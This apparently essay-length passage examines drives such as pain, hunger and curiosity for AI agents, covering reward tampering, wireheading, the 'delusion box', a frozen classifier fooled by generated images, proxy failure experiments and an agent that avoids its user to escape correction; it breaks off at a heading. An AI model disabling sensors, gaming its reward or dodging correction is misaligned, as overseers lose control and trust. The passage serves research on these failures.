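Even without a damage penalty, a robot might protect its wrist if it understood that a working arm would give it more to explore later. Moreno-Bote and colleagues' agent avoids a dead battery for the same reason. But the robot would have to know this before its first injury, when it has no experience of damage, whereas a damage penalty works without that knowledge. The penalty becomes more important as curiosity improves, because an agent that plans ahead for what it could learn, as Ady and colleagues recommend,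 can think of breaking its wrist without first doing so by accident.

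## Whether an agent can silence or fool its own drives

A damage penalty restrains a curious robot only as long as the robot can't switch it off. The surgeon Paul Brand met the same problem in people when he tried to build an artificial pain system at a leprosy hospital in Carville, Louisiana, for patients who had lost feeling in their hands and feet.

### Brand's artificial pain system

Leprosy and diabetes can both destroy the nerves that carry pain. Brand found that many of the injuries that followed came from ordinary pressure, repeated thousands of times. On a long walk, a healthy person shifts weight from one part of the foot to another as each gets sore, usually without noticing. Brand's patients kept the same stride and loaded the same spots until the skin broke down.

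Engineers at Louisiana State University made pressure and temperature sensors smaller than a shirt button, which Brand's team fitted into gloves and socks. In the first version, a device like a hearing aid hummed under normal pressure, buzzed at slight danger and made a piercing sound at real danger. A patient turning a screwdriver too hard would hear the alarm, decide it was false, and carry on. Blinking lights worked no better. The team then switched to electric shocks to the armpit, where most patients could still feel pain. Some volunteers dropped out, and others treated the shocks as punishment for breaking a rule, not as a sign that a hand was in danger.

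Charles, one of the most conscientious volunteers, was trying to loosen a rusted bolt on a motorcycle engine when his glove gave him a shock. He stopped, reached under his arm and disconnected a wire. Then he forced the bolt loose and reconnected the wire. Brand abandoned the project after five years and more than a million dollars. He concluded that natural pain protects people because it is unpleasant and they can't switch it off.

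The patients also had good reasons to distrust the equipment. Short circuits caused false alarms, the sensors wore out in a week or two, and the team struggled to find a setting that would allow a firm grip on a fork but not on broken glass. Patients might have respected a more accurate alarm. But Charles reconnected the wire, so he still wanted the system's protection, except while he dealt with this bolt.

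Another of Brand's stories suggests that a check doesn't have to hurt if someone else carries it out. John Davidson, who ran a large diabetes clinic in Atlanta, hired a podiatrist to examine every patient's bare feet at each visit. Many patients had been walking on open sores without mentioning them. The clinic soon halved its amputation rate. This is a before-and-after comparison at one clinic, but it fits the idea that patients were losing feet because nobody noticed their wounds.

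### People who feel no pain, or don't mind it

Some people never feel pain. Gwern collects cases, including Tanya, a patient of Brand's who bit off a fingertip as a small child and painted with the blood. By 11 she had lost both legs and most of her fingers. Other injuries build up slowly. A woman known as Miss C. didn't shift her weight when she stood or turn over in her sleep, and developed severe damage in her knees, hip and spine.

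A partial loss of pain can be less harmful than a total loss. Members of the Marsili family carry a mutation that weakens their perception of pain, and they feel it only briefly. They have had broken bones and scars but have avoided the worst injuries. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman with different mutations, had a hip replacement at 65 for severe joint damage that she said had never hurt. After the operation she rated her pain at 0 out of 10, apart from a single score of 1. She often noticed that she had burned herself only when she smelled the burn.

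Like people with pain asymbolia, patients who take morphine after a pain has begun sometimes report that the pain is as intense as before but no longer bothers them. People can also feel the unpleasantness without recognising the pain. One patient could not recognise heat or pain on one arm after a stroke damaged the areas of his brain that process touch. When researchers heated a spot on that arm, he became agitated and described a clearly unpleasant feeling somewhere in it, but would not call the feeling burning or even slight pain.

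One well-documented case is enough to show that two things can occur separately. These cases show that a person can sense pain without minding it, and can mind a harmful stimulus without recognising it as pain. They can't show how dangerous it is to live without pain, partly because doctors are more likely to hear about people who feel no pain when they have serious injuries, so milder cases may go uncounted. The conditions also have other effects. For example, Cameron is unusually forgetful, which could explain some of her burns.

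Most of these people lack both the sensation and the unpleasantness, so we can't tell from their injuries which one would have protected them. Asymbolia is a better test because people with it still feel the sensation but don't find it unpleasant. Gwern reports that they maim and even kill themselves, which suggests that the sensation isn't enough to protect them. However, asymbolia usually follows brain damage, which may impair judgement in other ways.

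### Gwern's case for pain that can't be dismissed

Gwern uses these cases to argue that pain has to be painful. The argument has four steps:

1. People plan by forecasting rewards, and their forecasts are often wrong.
2. Survival is the ultimate test of a plan, but a person who fails it can't learn from the result. A fast learner therefore needs an earlier check that is tied to something real, such as the condition of its skin and joints.
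3. The learner must not be able to dismiss this check. Otherwise it would do so whenever it felt sure of its plan, and people can feel just as sure of a bad plan as of a good one.
4. Pain is a check of this kind, because it enters into a person's planning as a cost whether or not the person wants it to.

Gwern contrasts this with Ezequiel Morsella's imaginary creature, which enjoys running across burning sand whenever that is the best way to reach water, a design that causes problems when there is no water.

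Suppose the creature expects the water to be worth 10, and the pain from the burns is worth −6. It will make the first run whether or not it can feel the burns, since 10 − 6 is positive. If it finds no water and the burns hurt, the run was worth −6, so after a few such runs it will learn to stay where it is, which is worth 0. If it has switched off its pain, the run was worth 0, the same as staying put, so nothing in its reward discourages it from trying again on burnt feet.

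### Overriding pain, and pain that is wrong

People are often right to override pain. They accept vaccinations, and a few have cut off a trapped hand to save their lives. This is consistent with Gwern's argument, because these people still feel the pain and weigh it in their decision. The basketball player Bob Gross, by contrast, had his pain removed before a game, when his team's doctor injected a strong painkiller into his injured ankle. A bone in the ankle broke during the game, and Gross ran up and down the court twice before he collapsed.

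However, the third step is too strong as a description of people, because the brain changes how much pain matters according to the circumstances. The anaesthesiologist Henry Beecher found that only one in four seriously wounded soldiers from the Anzio beachhead in the Second World War asked for morphine, compared with 80% of surgical patients he had seen in private practice. Ivan Pavlov repeatedly fed a dog just after a shock to one paw, until it wagged its tail at the shock, though it still reacted violently to a shock on another paw. Expectation and learning can therefore weaken the check, although people can't usually switch it off at will.

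Chronic pain is a more serious problem for the argument. It can persist when there is no injury to protect, and knowing this doesn't make it stop. In Gwern's account, pain is useful because a person can't reason it away, but this also prevents the person from correcting it when it is wrong. Gwern acknowledges that pain can backfire like this. Evolution could still favour pain that people can't dismiss, if ignored injuries did more harm on average than false pain.

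A designer has more options than evolution had. A designer could prevent a robot from changing its own damage penalty but let a technician adjust it, for instance to correct it after a sensor fault. Gwern also limits the argument to imperfect planners, and suggests that a machine able to foresee all possible damage from its movements wouldn't need painful pain.

### What an immutable cost protects

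In a passage that Byrnes quotes, LeCun writes that the hardwired cost in his design "must be immutable and not subject to learning (nor to external modifications)". This is meant to keep the agent's behaviour from collapsing or drifting in a bad direction. But an agent can bypass a drive without changing the code that computes it.

| Way round the drive | Example in a person | Example in a robot | Does immutable code prevent it? |
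|---|---|---|---|
| Change how reward is computed | Taking naltrexone, which blocks the rewarding effect of opioids | Setting the damage penalty to zero | Yes |
| Change the sensor | Numbing an injured ankle | Disabling a force sensor | No |
| Arrange the world so that a working sensor misreads it | Eating saccharin | Placing a picture in front of a camera | No |

*Illustration.*

A designer could try to make the sensors tamper-proof as well, but can't do the same for everything in front of them.

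In LeCun's design, the cost also depends on parts of the agent that do change, including the perception module that gives it a description of the world. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) explains why this matters. Suppose a robot is 90% sure that its wrist is broken and represents this as (0.1, 0.9), where the second number is the probability of a break. The frozen cost charges a penalty equal to the second number. If further training reverses the order of the numbers, the same belief becomes (0.9, 0.1), and the penalty drops from 0.9 to 0.1 even though the wrist is no better and the cost's code hasn't changed.

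LeCun also lets another module, the configurator, adjust the cost so that the agent behaves differently at different times. If the configurator can learn, it might learn to turn down the agent's pain.

### A frozen classifier that the agent learns to fool

Force and temperature are fairly easy to measure, but some of LeCun's proposed drives depend on recognising whether people are happy or in pain. Byrnes considers how a designer might build such a drive. People score each frame of video from the robot's camera on questions such as whether anyone nearby is experiencing joy, and a neural network learns to predict the scores. The designer then freezes the network and makes its output part of the hardwired cost.

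In Byrnes's example, the agent discovers that films of happy people also get good scores. It starts making its own films, and while adjusting the picture it finds odd textures that the network scores far above any real scene. It then wants to watch these on a loop. The agent has fooled the network without altering it, by finding inputs that are unlike anything in the training data and that the network scores wrongly.

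A robot can find errors in its reward network much more easily by searching for them. In a thought experiment, if the network badly overrates one image in a million, a robot that sees a thousand unrelated images has about a 0.1% chance of meeting an overrated one. A robot that generates and tests ten million images can expect to find ten, and it also learns from each success where to look next.

Freezing the network stops the agent from corrupting it, but the designer would have to unfreeze it to repair it by labeling the strange images and retraining.

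Even with a perfect classifier, an agent that searches many unusual plans will tend to find ones its critic wrongly rates as excellent.

### Agents that can alter their own inputs

Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, traces the word "wireheading" to a 1954 experiment in which James Olds and Peter Milner let rats press a bar that sent current through a wire to the brain's reward centre. According to Everitt and colleagues, the rats forgot to eat and sleep. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as a special case of reward hacking, in which the agent interferes with the measurement itself. A better description of the task can prevent other kinds of reward hacking, but preventing wireheading requires keeping the agent from gaining control of its reward signal.

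In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau study this problem for idealised agents with unlimited computing power. They place a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. The agent can program the box to replace anything it observes, including its reward, but at first it can't change its own code. This restriction is close to the immutability that LeCun asks for.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let P be the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists, and r̄ the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P, because a working box can always supply a reward of 1. Not using it is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), which generously assumes a perfect reward if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box once

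P > 1/(2 − r̄)

If the agent's average reward is 0.5, being 67% sure that the box exists is enough for it to use the box. If the average is 0.9, 91% is enough. Doing well at its task makes the agent slower to use the box but doesn't stop it.

Ring and Orseau argue that an agent with a fixed goal would also use the box, because it judges success by what it observes. An agent rewarded for correct predictions would use it too, to feed itself an easily predicted sequence. A knowledge-seeking agent would not use the box, because it learns nothing about the world from observations it has written itself. This favours curiosity as a drive, provided the agent is rewarded for information about the world and not just for surprise.

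These results are less certain than their notation makes them look. Ring and Orseau call them "statements" supported by "arguments", and *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes that the arguments are not complete proofs.

In a second version, the world can also change or delete the agent's code. An agent that has set its reward to 1 can then lose that reward only by losing the program that keeps it there. Ring and Orseau argue that in a simplified case, where the agent can still see what is really happening, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to survive. Unlike the rats, which neglected food, an agent that planned ahead would protect whatever it needed to keep its reward at 1.

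Agents that learn by trial and error can behave differently from these ideal planners. When Metoyer gave agents an action that reset their needs, nearly all of them failed their task, but they didn't all use the action compulsively. Agents whose needs grew slowly used it on about 6% to 10% of steps, less than the 14% expected from random choice. Metoyer therefore describes the result as a failure to learn the task rather than as learning to tamper.

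### Removing the reason to tamper

One way to stop an agent from tampering with its reward system is to isolate or encrypt that system. Everitt and colleagues don't expect this to keep working, because a capable enough agent may get past most defences. They look instead for designs in which the agent gains nothing by tampering.

Suppose a shortcut earns a robot a reward of 3 but bends a joint, which carries a penalty of 5. Taking the shortcut is worth −2, so the robot should stay on the main route, which is worth 0. But if it could first set the penalty to zero, it would receive 3, and an ordinary reward-maximising agent prefers that plan. Everitt and colleagues' first remedy is to have the agent score every plan with its current reward function. The plan to remove the penalty then scores −2, because the current function still subtracts 5 for the bent joint.

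This doesn't protect the sensor. If the robot plans to disable its force sensor, it predicts a reading of zero, so even the present reward function gives the plan a score of 3 again. The second remedy, which Everitt and colleagues credit to Hibbard, is to base reward on what the agent believes about the world rather than the raw reading. A robot that disables its sensor still expects the joint to bend, so the plan scores −2.

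Both remedies work only under certain conditions. An agent that scores plans with its present reward function can have a reason to resist correction. In one example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent is meant to collect diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. Visiting the user would correct the mistake. If the agent foresees how the correction would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and collects rocks. If it plans as though its reward function will never change, it has no reason to avoid the user, so it receives the correction and collects diamonds.

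Rewarding an agent based on its beliefs works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly. Otherwise the agent may seek out beliefs that the function misinterprets, much as Byrnes's agent sought out misleading pictures. The agent's observations must also show, at least sometimes, whether it has done its task. Neither remedy helps if the designer has chosen the wrong reward.

### Learned values that override a drive

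Everitt and colleagues deliberately exclude agents that have learned aims of their own. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes describes how such aims can outweigh a reward, as when people refuse a drug like heroin.

Some people go further and change what they will find rewarding. Someone addicted to opioids may take naltrexone, which blocks much of the pleasure of the drug. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant. Byrnes describes both as ways people edit their own reward function to match their values.

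Charles disconnected his glove to remove a penalty that interfered with fixing his motorcycle. A person taking naltrexone similarly removes a reward that interferes with staying off opioids. The second choice seems wiser because its aim is better for the person's health. Editing a drive is therefore only as safe as the values that guide it, and an agent with bad values may be just as confident in them.

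It also matters when an agent can turn off a penalty. Charles could disconnect the wire at the moment the shock became inconvenient. Someone who takes disulfiram in the morning has set up an artificial penalty for drinking that they can't undo when they want a drink that evening, though they can skip the next dose.

A designer may no longer be able to tell from an agent's reward function what the agent will try to do. Immutable code would stop a robot from editing its penalty for damage, but the robot could still accept the penalty for the sake of something it had learned to value more. The reward signal can usually correct such a mistake afterwards. Byrnes points out that the correction comes too late if the agent's plan was to edit the reward function, because the agent has by then changed the signal that would have corrected it.

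## When a changed environment separates a drive from its goal

When an agent's surroundings change, it can satisfy a drive without serving the drive's goal, even if it never interferes with its reward or sensors. The usual example is people's liking for sweet food. Sweetness is a good sign of energy in wild plants, but a diet drink tastes sweet and provides almost no energy.

### Sweetness before and after sweeteners

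Suppose an animal can at first find only the top four foods in this table.

| Food | Sweetness | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 0 | 1 |
| Unripe fruit | 1 | 2 |
| Ripe fruit | 3 | 3 |
| Honey | 4 | 4 |
| Sugar-free jelly | 3 | 0 |
| Diet cola | 5 | 0 |

*Illustration: invented scores per serving, from 0 to 5.*

The correlation between sweetness and energy is 0.99 among the first four foods but 0.02 among all six. An animal that always eats the sweetest food gets 4 units of energy per serving at first and none once diet cola is available, although its tongue works as before.

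Even a high correlation between sweetness and energy may not help an animal that seeks out the sweetest food. If one serving in 101 is diet cola and the rest are equal shares of the first four foods, the correlation across all servings is 0.91. Sweetness would then be a good guide to energy for an animal that ate whatever it found, but an animal that sought out the sweetest food would still end up eating only diet cola.

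A correlation holds only for the situations and behaviour in which it was measured. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) accordingly defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true one over the situations and actions of a "base policy", an existing way of behaving. Under this definition, the two rewards can differ by any amount in situations that the base policy never reaches.

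John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that pursuing a proxy tends to lead to situations in which the proxy fails. Sweeteners fit this pattern, since manufacturers had a reason to make them only because people already liked sweetness.

### The argument from human evolution

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use this history as evidence about AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a taste for sugar and fat once led people to eat healthily. He said technology, through inventions like Oreos and Doritos, then turned a small gap between what people pursued and what was good for them into a large one.

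Applied to designed drives, the argument has four steps:

1. Human drives spread because, in the environments of the time, people who had them left more descendants.
2. In modern conditions, people can satisfy the same drives without leaving descendants, and often choose to.
3. Designers also choose drives by how well they lead to an objective in a limited set of environments.
4. Designed drives should therefore come apart from their objective too, once an agent has new options.

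The evidence for the second step is mixed. The World Health Organization estimates that about one adult in six was obese in 2022, so the taste for rich food now harms many people's health. On fertility, a commenter on the essay *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* puts the world average at 2.3 children per woman, still above the 2.1 that keeps a population stable, though many rich countries are below that level. According to the essay, forms of condom are at least 5,000 years old, and many premodern peoples knew of herbal contraceptives. The recent change is presumably that contraception is more reliable and available, and that people want to do more other things with their lives.

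Yudkowsky and Soares also hold that nobody could have predicted where human drives would separate from their goals. Robin Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* paraphrases them as saying that it would have been very hard to foresee that humans would like ice cream, sucralose or sex with contraception. The food table shows why this is hard, since an observer who saw an animal choose honey over leaves couldn't tell whether it wanted sweetness or energy. Both drives would lead to the same choices until someone offered the animal a food or drink that was sweet but had almost no energy, such as diet cola.

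In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Kaj Sotala disputes the usual wording of the first step. Sotala argues that fitness measures how strongly selection acts on a trait and isn't something evolution aims at, so people can't have missed the target. This is right about biology, but the argument above still holds, because its first step doesn't mention a target and a designer does have an objective that an agent can miss.

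In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares separates two claims. The first, which Soares hopes is uncontroversial, is that people regularly trade reproduction off against other things they value. The second is that the future would not be particularly good if an AI valued goodness only in the way that people value reproduction. The four steps support the first kind of claim. They give a reason to expect some gap between a drive and its objective, but they don't establish how large the gap will be or how much harm it will do.

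### Eight billion people

Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment* replies that the drives succeeded by the only measure that counts, the number of copies of human genes. By that measure, humans have outdone a typical great ape species by a factor of more than 10,000. The drives would have failed if a species had become so intelligent that it stopped reproducing and died out, but archaeologists have found no ruins of such a species.

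Cannell also expects the remaining failures to correct themselves. If other drives stopped producing children, the genes of people who want children for their own sake would become more common. A minority of 5% that has twice as many children as everyone else would become the majority in five generations, provided its children keep its preferences.

Critics in the comments answer that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the size of the population. Suppose people have two surviving children each on average. A new gene gives its carriers 0.1 more than non-carriers, but as it spreads it lowers everybody's average, by 0.5 once everyone has it. Carriers always have more surviving children than non-carriers, so the gene spreads to everyone. The average is then 1.6, and the population shrinks by a fifth each generation. Cannell responds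 that such a gene fails in the long run and that selection between groups produces defences against it. The critics reply that most selection happens within a species.

This dispute matters less to a designer than it seems to. Population size accumulates over time, so eight billion people are good evidence that the drives worked for most of human history but weak evidence that they still do. The missing ruins are also weak evidence, because only one known species has developed advanced technology. Most importantly, Cannell's measure scores a whole species, so the score can be high even when many individuals' drives fail to achieve their goal. The maker of a million robot vacuum cleaners might accept that standard, but someone who depends on a single robot nurse would not, because they need that robot to work and can't wait five generations for a better one.

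Ainslie (2024), in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, calls the link between what people find rewarding and what helps them reproduce "purely historic". Selection may be correcting some drives, for instance through a gene that makes alcohol less attractive in some populations, but this takes generations, and in the meantime people act on the rewards they have.

### What designers can see and evolution couldn't

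Quintin Pope rejects the comparison between evolution and AI training. People come to love ice cream through ordinary reward learning: they eat it and find it rewarding. Natural selection had fixed that reward long before ice cream existed, and could not promptly reduce it when people began eating ice cream. An AI's designer can observe what the AI does and promptly reduce the reward for it. Pope therefore advises, as quoted by a reader in a discussion of *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions."

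Pope argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that human abilities took off for reasons specific to evolution, when culture suddenly let each generation build on what the last had learned. According to a passage quoted in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, comparable mechanisms in AI should produce a smaller jump. If so, designers would have more time to notice that a drive no longer serves its goal.

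Dog breeding might be a closer parallel than natural selection. A breeder who wants gentle dogs sees how each litter turns out and doesn't breed from the ones that bite.

The reader who quoted Pope's advice asked what happens if someone rewards a bad action on purpose. An honest designer may also reward one by accident, because an action that raises a proxy doesn't always look bad. Designers who watch an agent can correct its behaviour only in situations that have already come up. The first time a robot meets something new, it acts on the drives it has. That is tolerable if its mistake is minor, like a person eating an ice cream, but much less so if the mistake is irreversible.

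Pope's reply is also weaker for the agents most like animals. A robot that leaves the factory with hardwired drives and then learns by itself in an unfamiliar house is in much the same position as the person who discovers ice cream. The reply does support a design in which the maker keeps observing the robot and can adjust its drives.

### Rat tails, dopamine and red fish

The dispute about evolution is part of a wider debate that John and colleagues started in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. Their first example is from Hanoi, where the French colonial government paid a bounty for each rat tail in 1902. Residents handed in thousands of tails. Soon people saw live rats without tails in the streets, perhaps released so they could breed, and some residents had started rat farms.

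John and colleagues propose that the same thing happens in brains, firms and animal populations:

| Setting | Goal | Proxy | How they come apart | What limits the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | Health or fitness | Dopamine signals | Addictive drugs act on dopamine directly | Self-control, law, social pressure |
| Firm | Useful typing | Keystrokes | Typists tap one key through lunch | Competition from other firms |
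| Choice of mate in fish | A healthy male | Red colour | Some males make other red pigments, possibly more cheaply | Selection against females that are easily fooled |

On this account, a proxy comes under pressure only when something rewards or selects on the basis of it and there are ways of raising it that don't lead to the goal. This doesn't require anyone to cheat on purpose. For example, patterns of brain activity have no intentions, but a drug strengthens whichever ones lead to taking more of it.

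In an interview published by the University of Bonn (2023), one of the team says that a measure under pressure need not become useless, and that competitive markets are one thing that limits the gap between the measure and the goal. A firm that pays for pointless keystrokes loses money and may go out of business. John and colleagues expect the worst failures where nothing penalizes whoever sets a bad proxy. In one apocryphal story, a Soviet factory judged by the number of nails it made produced millions of flimsy ones, then made a single enormous nail when it was judged by weight.

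Biologists disagree about how often drives fail in this way. Some argue that a signal that has lasted must be reliable, since selection would otherwise have removed the animals that relied on it. Others reply that this assumes selection has had enough time to do so. The second view seems more relevant to drives in a changing world, because the environment may change again before selection has corrected them.

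Economists have worked out that the easier it is to raise a measure without serving the goal, the weaker the incentive attached to that measure should be. This helps explain why so many firms pay fixed wages. The equivalent for an agent is a small weight on any drive it could satisfy without serving the goal.

Ainslie objects that people learn and plan by reward, so a stable preference for few children is their own goal. Ainslie would say that a proxy has hijacked someone only when the preference is temporary, like a craving that the person regrets the next day. This test is sensible for people, who are entitled to their own goals, but it doesn't help a designer, for whom a robot's calm, lasting preference for something useless is as much a failure as a craving.

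### Proxies under stronger optimisation

In experiments with artificial agents, the experimenter specifies both the proxy and the true reward, which avoids the arguments about what evolved drives are for. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed proxies in four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and varied the agents' capability, mainly by changing the size of their neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

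The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly once the networks passed a certain size. One traffic proxy rewarded average speed, although the designers wanted short journeys. Smaller networks let a car merge onto a highway, which slowed the other traffic a little, but larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. Average speed rose because the many cars already on the highway moved faster, while the stopped car remained on the ramp.

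The true reward tended to fall with larger networks, and also with longer training in Riverraid, finer control of acceleration in the traffic simulation and more testing for infection in the epidemic simulation. The proxies weren't obviously bad, since in most of the cases Pan and colleagues checked, they still had a clear positive correlation with the true reward, as sweetness did with energy when diet cola was one serving in 101.

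Pan and colleagues deliberately chose flawed proxies, so the five-out-of-nine failure rate does not estimate how often proxies fail in practice. Whether some results count as failures also depends on which reward is treated as the true one. In their insulin task, the proxy is the patient's health risk and the true reward is the cost of treatment, so a larger network counts as failing because it keeps the patient safer at greater expense. Laidlaw and colleagues also use an insulin simulation, but they treat health as the true reward.

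Pan and colleagues' work also bears on Pope's reply. They tested whether a program could spot harmful policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted network. Each of the three detectors they report did well on some of the five tasks, but on at least one task each ranked a harmful policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one less than 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Designers can watch an agent in a way that evolution could not, but they may not recognise harmful behaviour.

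### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues tested a remedy that follows from their definition. If a proxy is reliable only near existing behaviour, the agent should pursue it but be penalised for entering situations that the existing behaviour rarely reaches.

| Task | Existing behaviour | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
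| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

*True reward, where higher is better. Medians of five training runs.*

In all five tasks, agents that optimised only the proxy did worse than the existing behaviour, while agents trained with the added penalty did better. The penalised agents achieved about 85% of the improvement gained by training on the true reward in the traffic and insulin tasks, but only about 11% in the epidemic task.

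The penalty has to apply to the situations an agent reaches, because small changes in its actions can add up. In the insulin task, an agent stayed close to the existing behaviour at each step, giving only slightly less insulin, yet the patient's blood sugar drifted far outside the healthy range. When the penalty applied only to actions, the best result was −73.4, slightly worse than leaving the existing behaviour unchanged.

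Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × d) / r

Here r is the correlation under the existing behaviour, and d, the square root of the χ² divergence, measures how far the agent's situations and actions have moved from that behaviour. Both gains are in standard deviations. With r at 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the true gain at distance 1.2 is at least (1 − 0.6 × 1.2) / 0.8 = 0.35. At distance 2, the formula gives −0.25, so the agent may have made things worse. The guarantee doesn't cover anything the existing behaviour never includes. For an animal used to fruit and honey, that would include drinking diet cola.

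A weakness of the experiments is that finding the best penalty strength for each task, which the table shows, required the true reward, and a designer normally can't measure that. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point this out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They avoid the problem by training the agent against the worst possible true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy, though the designer still has to guess the correlation. In the same five kinds of task, their method had better worst-case results than the earlier penalty and stayed competitive on the actual true reward. They also found that agents strayed into unfamiliar situations partly because the network that measures distance had too little training, and training it more reduced the problem.

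*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that a high proxy reward correlates with real quality early in a large language model's training, but stops doing so as the model moves into unfamiliar territory. The model learns to look good to whatever evaluates it, and the result seldom looks like a collapse.

### How far this applies to drives

Average speed and insulin costs aren't drives, so these results apply to drives only in part. The guarantee covers any reward that correlates with an objective, including one based on battery level or contact force. The three types of flaw that Pan and colleagues distinguish also apply. A reward can give the right things the wrong weights, as when a robot's hunger drive outweighs its work. It can measure the wrong thing, as when a pain signal measures force but the danger is heat. It can also measure in too few places, as when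 a robot has pressure sensors on its hands but none on its back.

Some drives should be more reliable than these proxies. A need with a set point offers little further reward once the agent has met it, whereas average speed can always increase. A damage penalty usually accompanies a task reward and only has to rule out some actions. But drives have failed even in small, unchanging worlds, as with the agents that opened boxes instead of eating and those that endlessly picked up and dropped a key.

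Curiosity is the hardest case because a curiosity bonus rewards an agent for leaving familiar situations, which Laidlaw and colleagues' remedy penalizes. A designer who wants both could let the robot explore while limiting what it can affect, such as in a room with nothing breakable, and apply the penalty when it goes back to work.

### Drives that change over generations

If a fixed drive fails when the world changes, one response is to let drives change too. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, simulated this in a world where plants grow and creatures called Ents eat, age, breed and die. Each Ent inherits from its mother weights that determine how rewarding various things are, and expectations of how much reward each thing should bring. The Ent's own experience revises both, and it passes the revised versions on to its offspring.

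Bailey gave the Ents no fitness score and no reward for surviving. The population still gave up a harmful behaviour that had been rewarding at first, did more of a beneficial one, and responded appropriately to new objects.

That is encouraging if the goal is for a population to persist, but nothing in the process directs the drives towards a designer's objective. If a fleet of robots revised their rewards this way, their drives would shift towards whatever kept the robots running. The designer would have to make survival depend on usefulness, for example by copying reward weights only from robots whose owners were satisfied.

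Robots are better suited than companies to evolutionary selection because their software can be copied exactly. Gwern points out that evolution needs variation, selection and faithful copying, and that companies have only the first two, because a successful firm can't clone itself. But each robot's working life still yields only one result by which to judge its drives, so selection will keep the drives suited to the environment only if the environment changes more slowly than those results arrive.

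### Several proxies at once

A designer can also combine proxies that fail in different ways, as with curiosity bonuses. Suppose the reward for the animal in the food table is the lower of two scores, one for sweetness and one for the energy its gut absorbs. Diet cola now earns 0 and honey earns 4, so the animal goes back to honey.

*Where does value come from?*, by Juechems and Summerfield, proposes that people learn set points for goals such as financial stability, moral worth and health, as well as for food and warmth, and try to reduce the largest shortfall. A person who pursued one goal to excess would fall behind on the others and turn to them instead. This is a theory of human choice, and nobody has shown that using set points this way protects an artificial agent from a bad proxy.

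The direct evidence is less encouraging. Liu and colleagues tried an ensemble of several learned reward models on a language model. The ensemble improved only slightly on the language model's existing behaviour, and its worst-case score was lower than that of their own method, probably because similar reward models make similar mistakes. The animal with two scores has the same problem. An ordinary sugary cola is sweet and full of energy, so it would pass both tests, but an animal that lived on it would be malnourished.

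## Whether a general agent built on such drives would serve people

Most of the robots and programs described so far have one job. LeCun, Silver and Sutton want to build agents that can do almost anything, and they expect these agents to serve people if designers give them suitable rewards. Byrnes, who works on the same kind of agent, thinks nobody yet knows what those rewards are. He also thinks hunger, pain and curiosity would make such an agent harder to control.

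### How LeCun's agent would choose its actions

In LeCun's 2022 design, the agent decides what to do by predicting how uncomfortable each plan would make it:

1. A perception module estimates the state of the world from the sensors.
2. An actor module proposes a series of actions.
3. A world model predicts the states those actions would lead to.
4. A cost module adds up the agent's discomfort in the predicted states.
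5. The actor revises the series until the total is low, and the agent carries out the first action or the first few.

The agent then observes the result and starts again. It stores its past states and the discomfort in each, so that the critic can learn to forecast discomfort. Planning like this is slow, so the agent also trains a faster policy to imitate its planned choices in familiar situations.

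The discomfort in a state s is a weighted sum:

C(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + …

Each IC is a hardwired cost, such as hunger or pain, and each TC is a forecast from the critic. The weights u and v come from the configurator, the module that prepares the agent for its current task.

LeCun also suggests some social drives. The agent would find it rewarding to be with people, to receive their praise and to see them happy, and it would find their pain unpleasant.

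Suppose a delivery robot can squeeze past someone in a narrow passage, hurting them slightly, or take a longer way round. Squeezing past carries a penalty of 1 for energy and 0.5 for human pain, while the longer way carries a penalty of 2 for energy and none for pain. If both weights are 1, the totals are 1.5 and 2, so the robot squeezes past. If the weight on human pain is 3, the totals are 2.5 and 2, so it goes round. The hardwired penalties are the same in both cases, so even if they can't be changed, the configurator also affects how considerate the robot is. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) lists how to build and train the configurator as an open question.

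### What LeCun has said since

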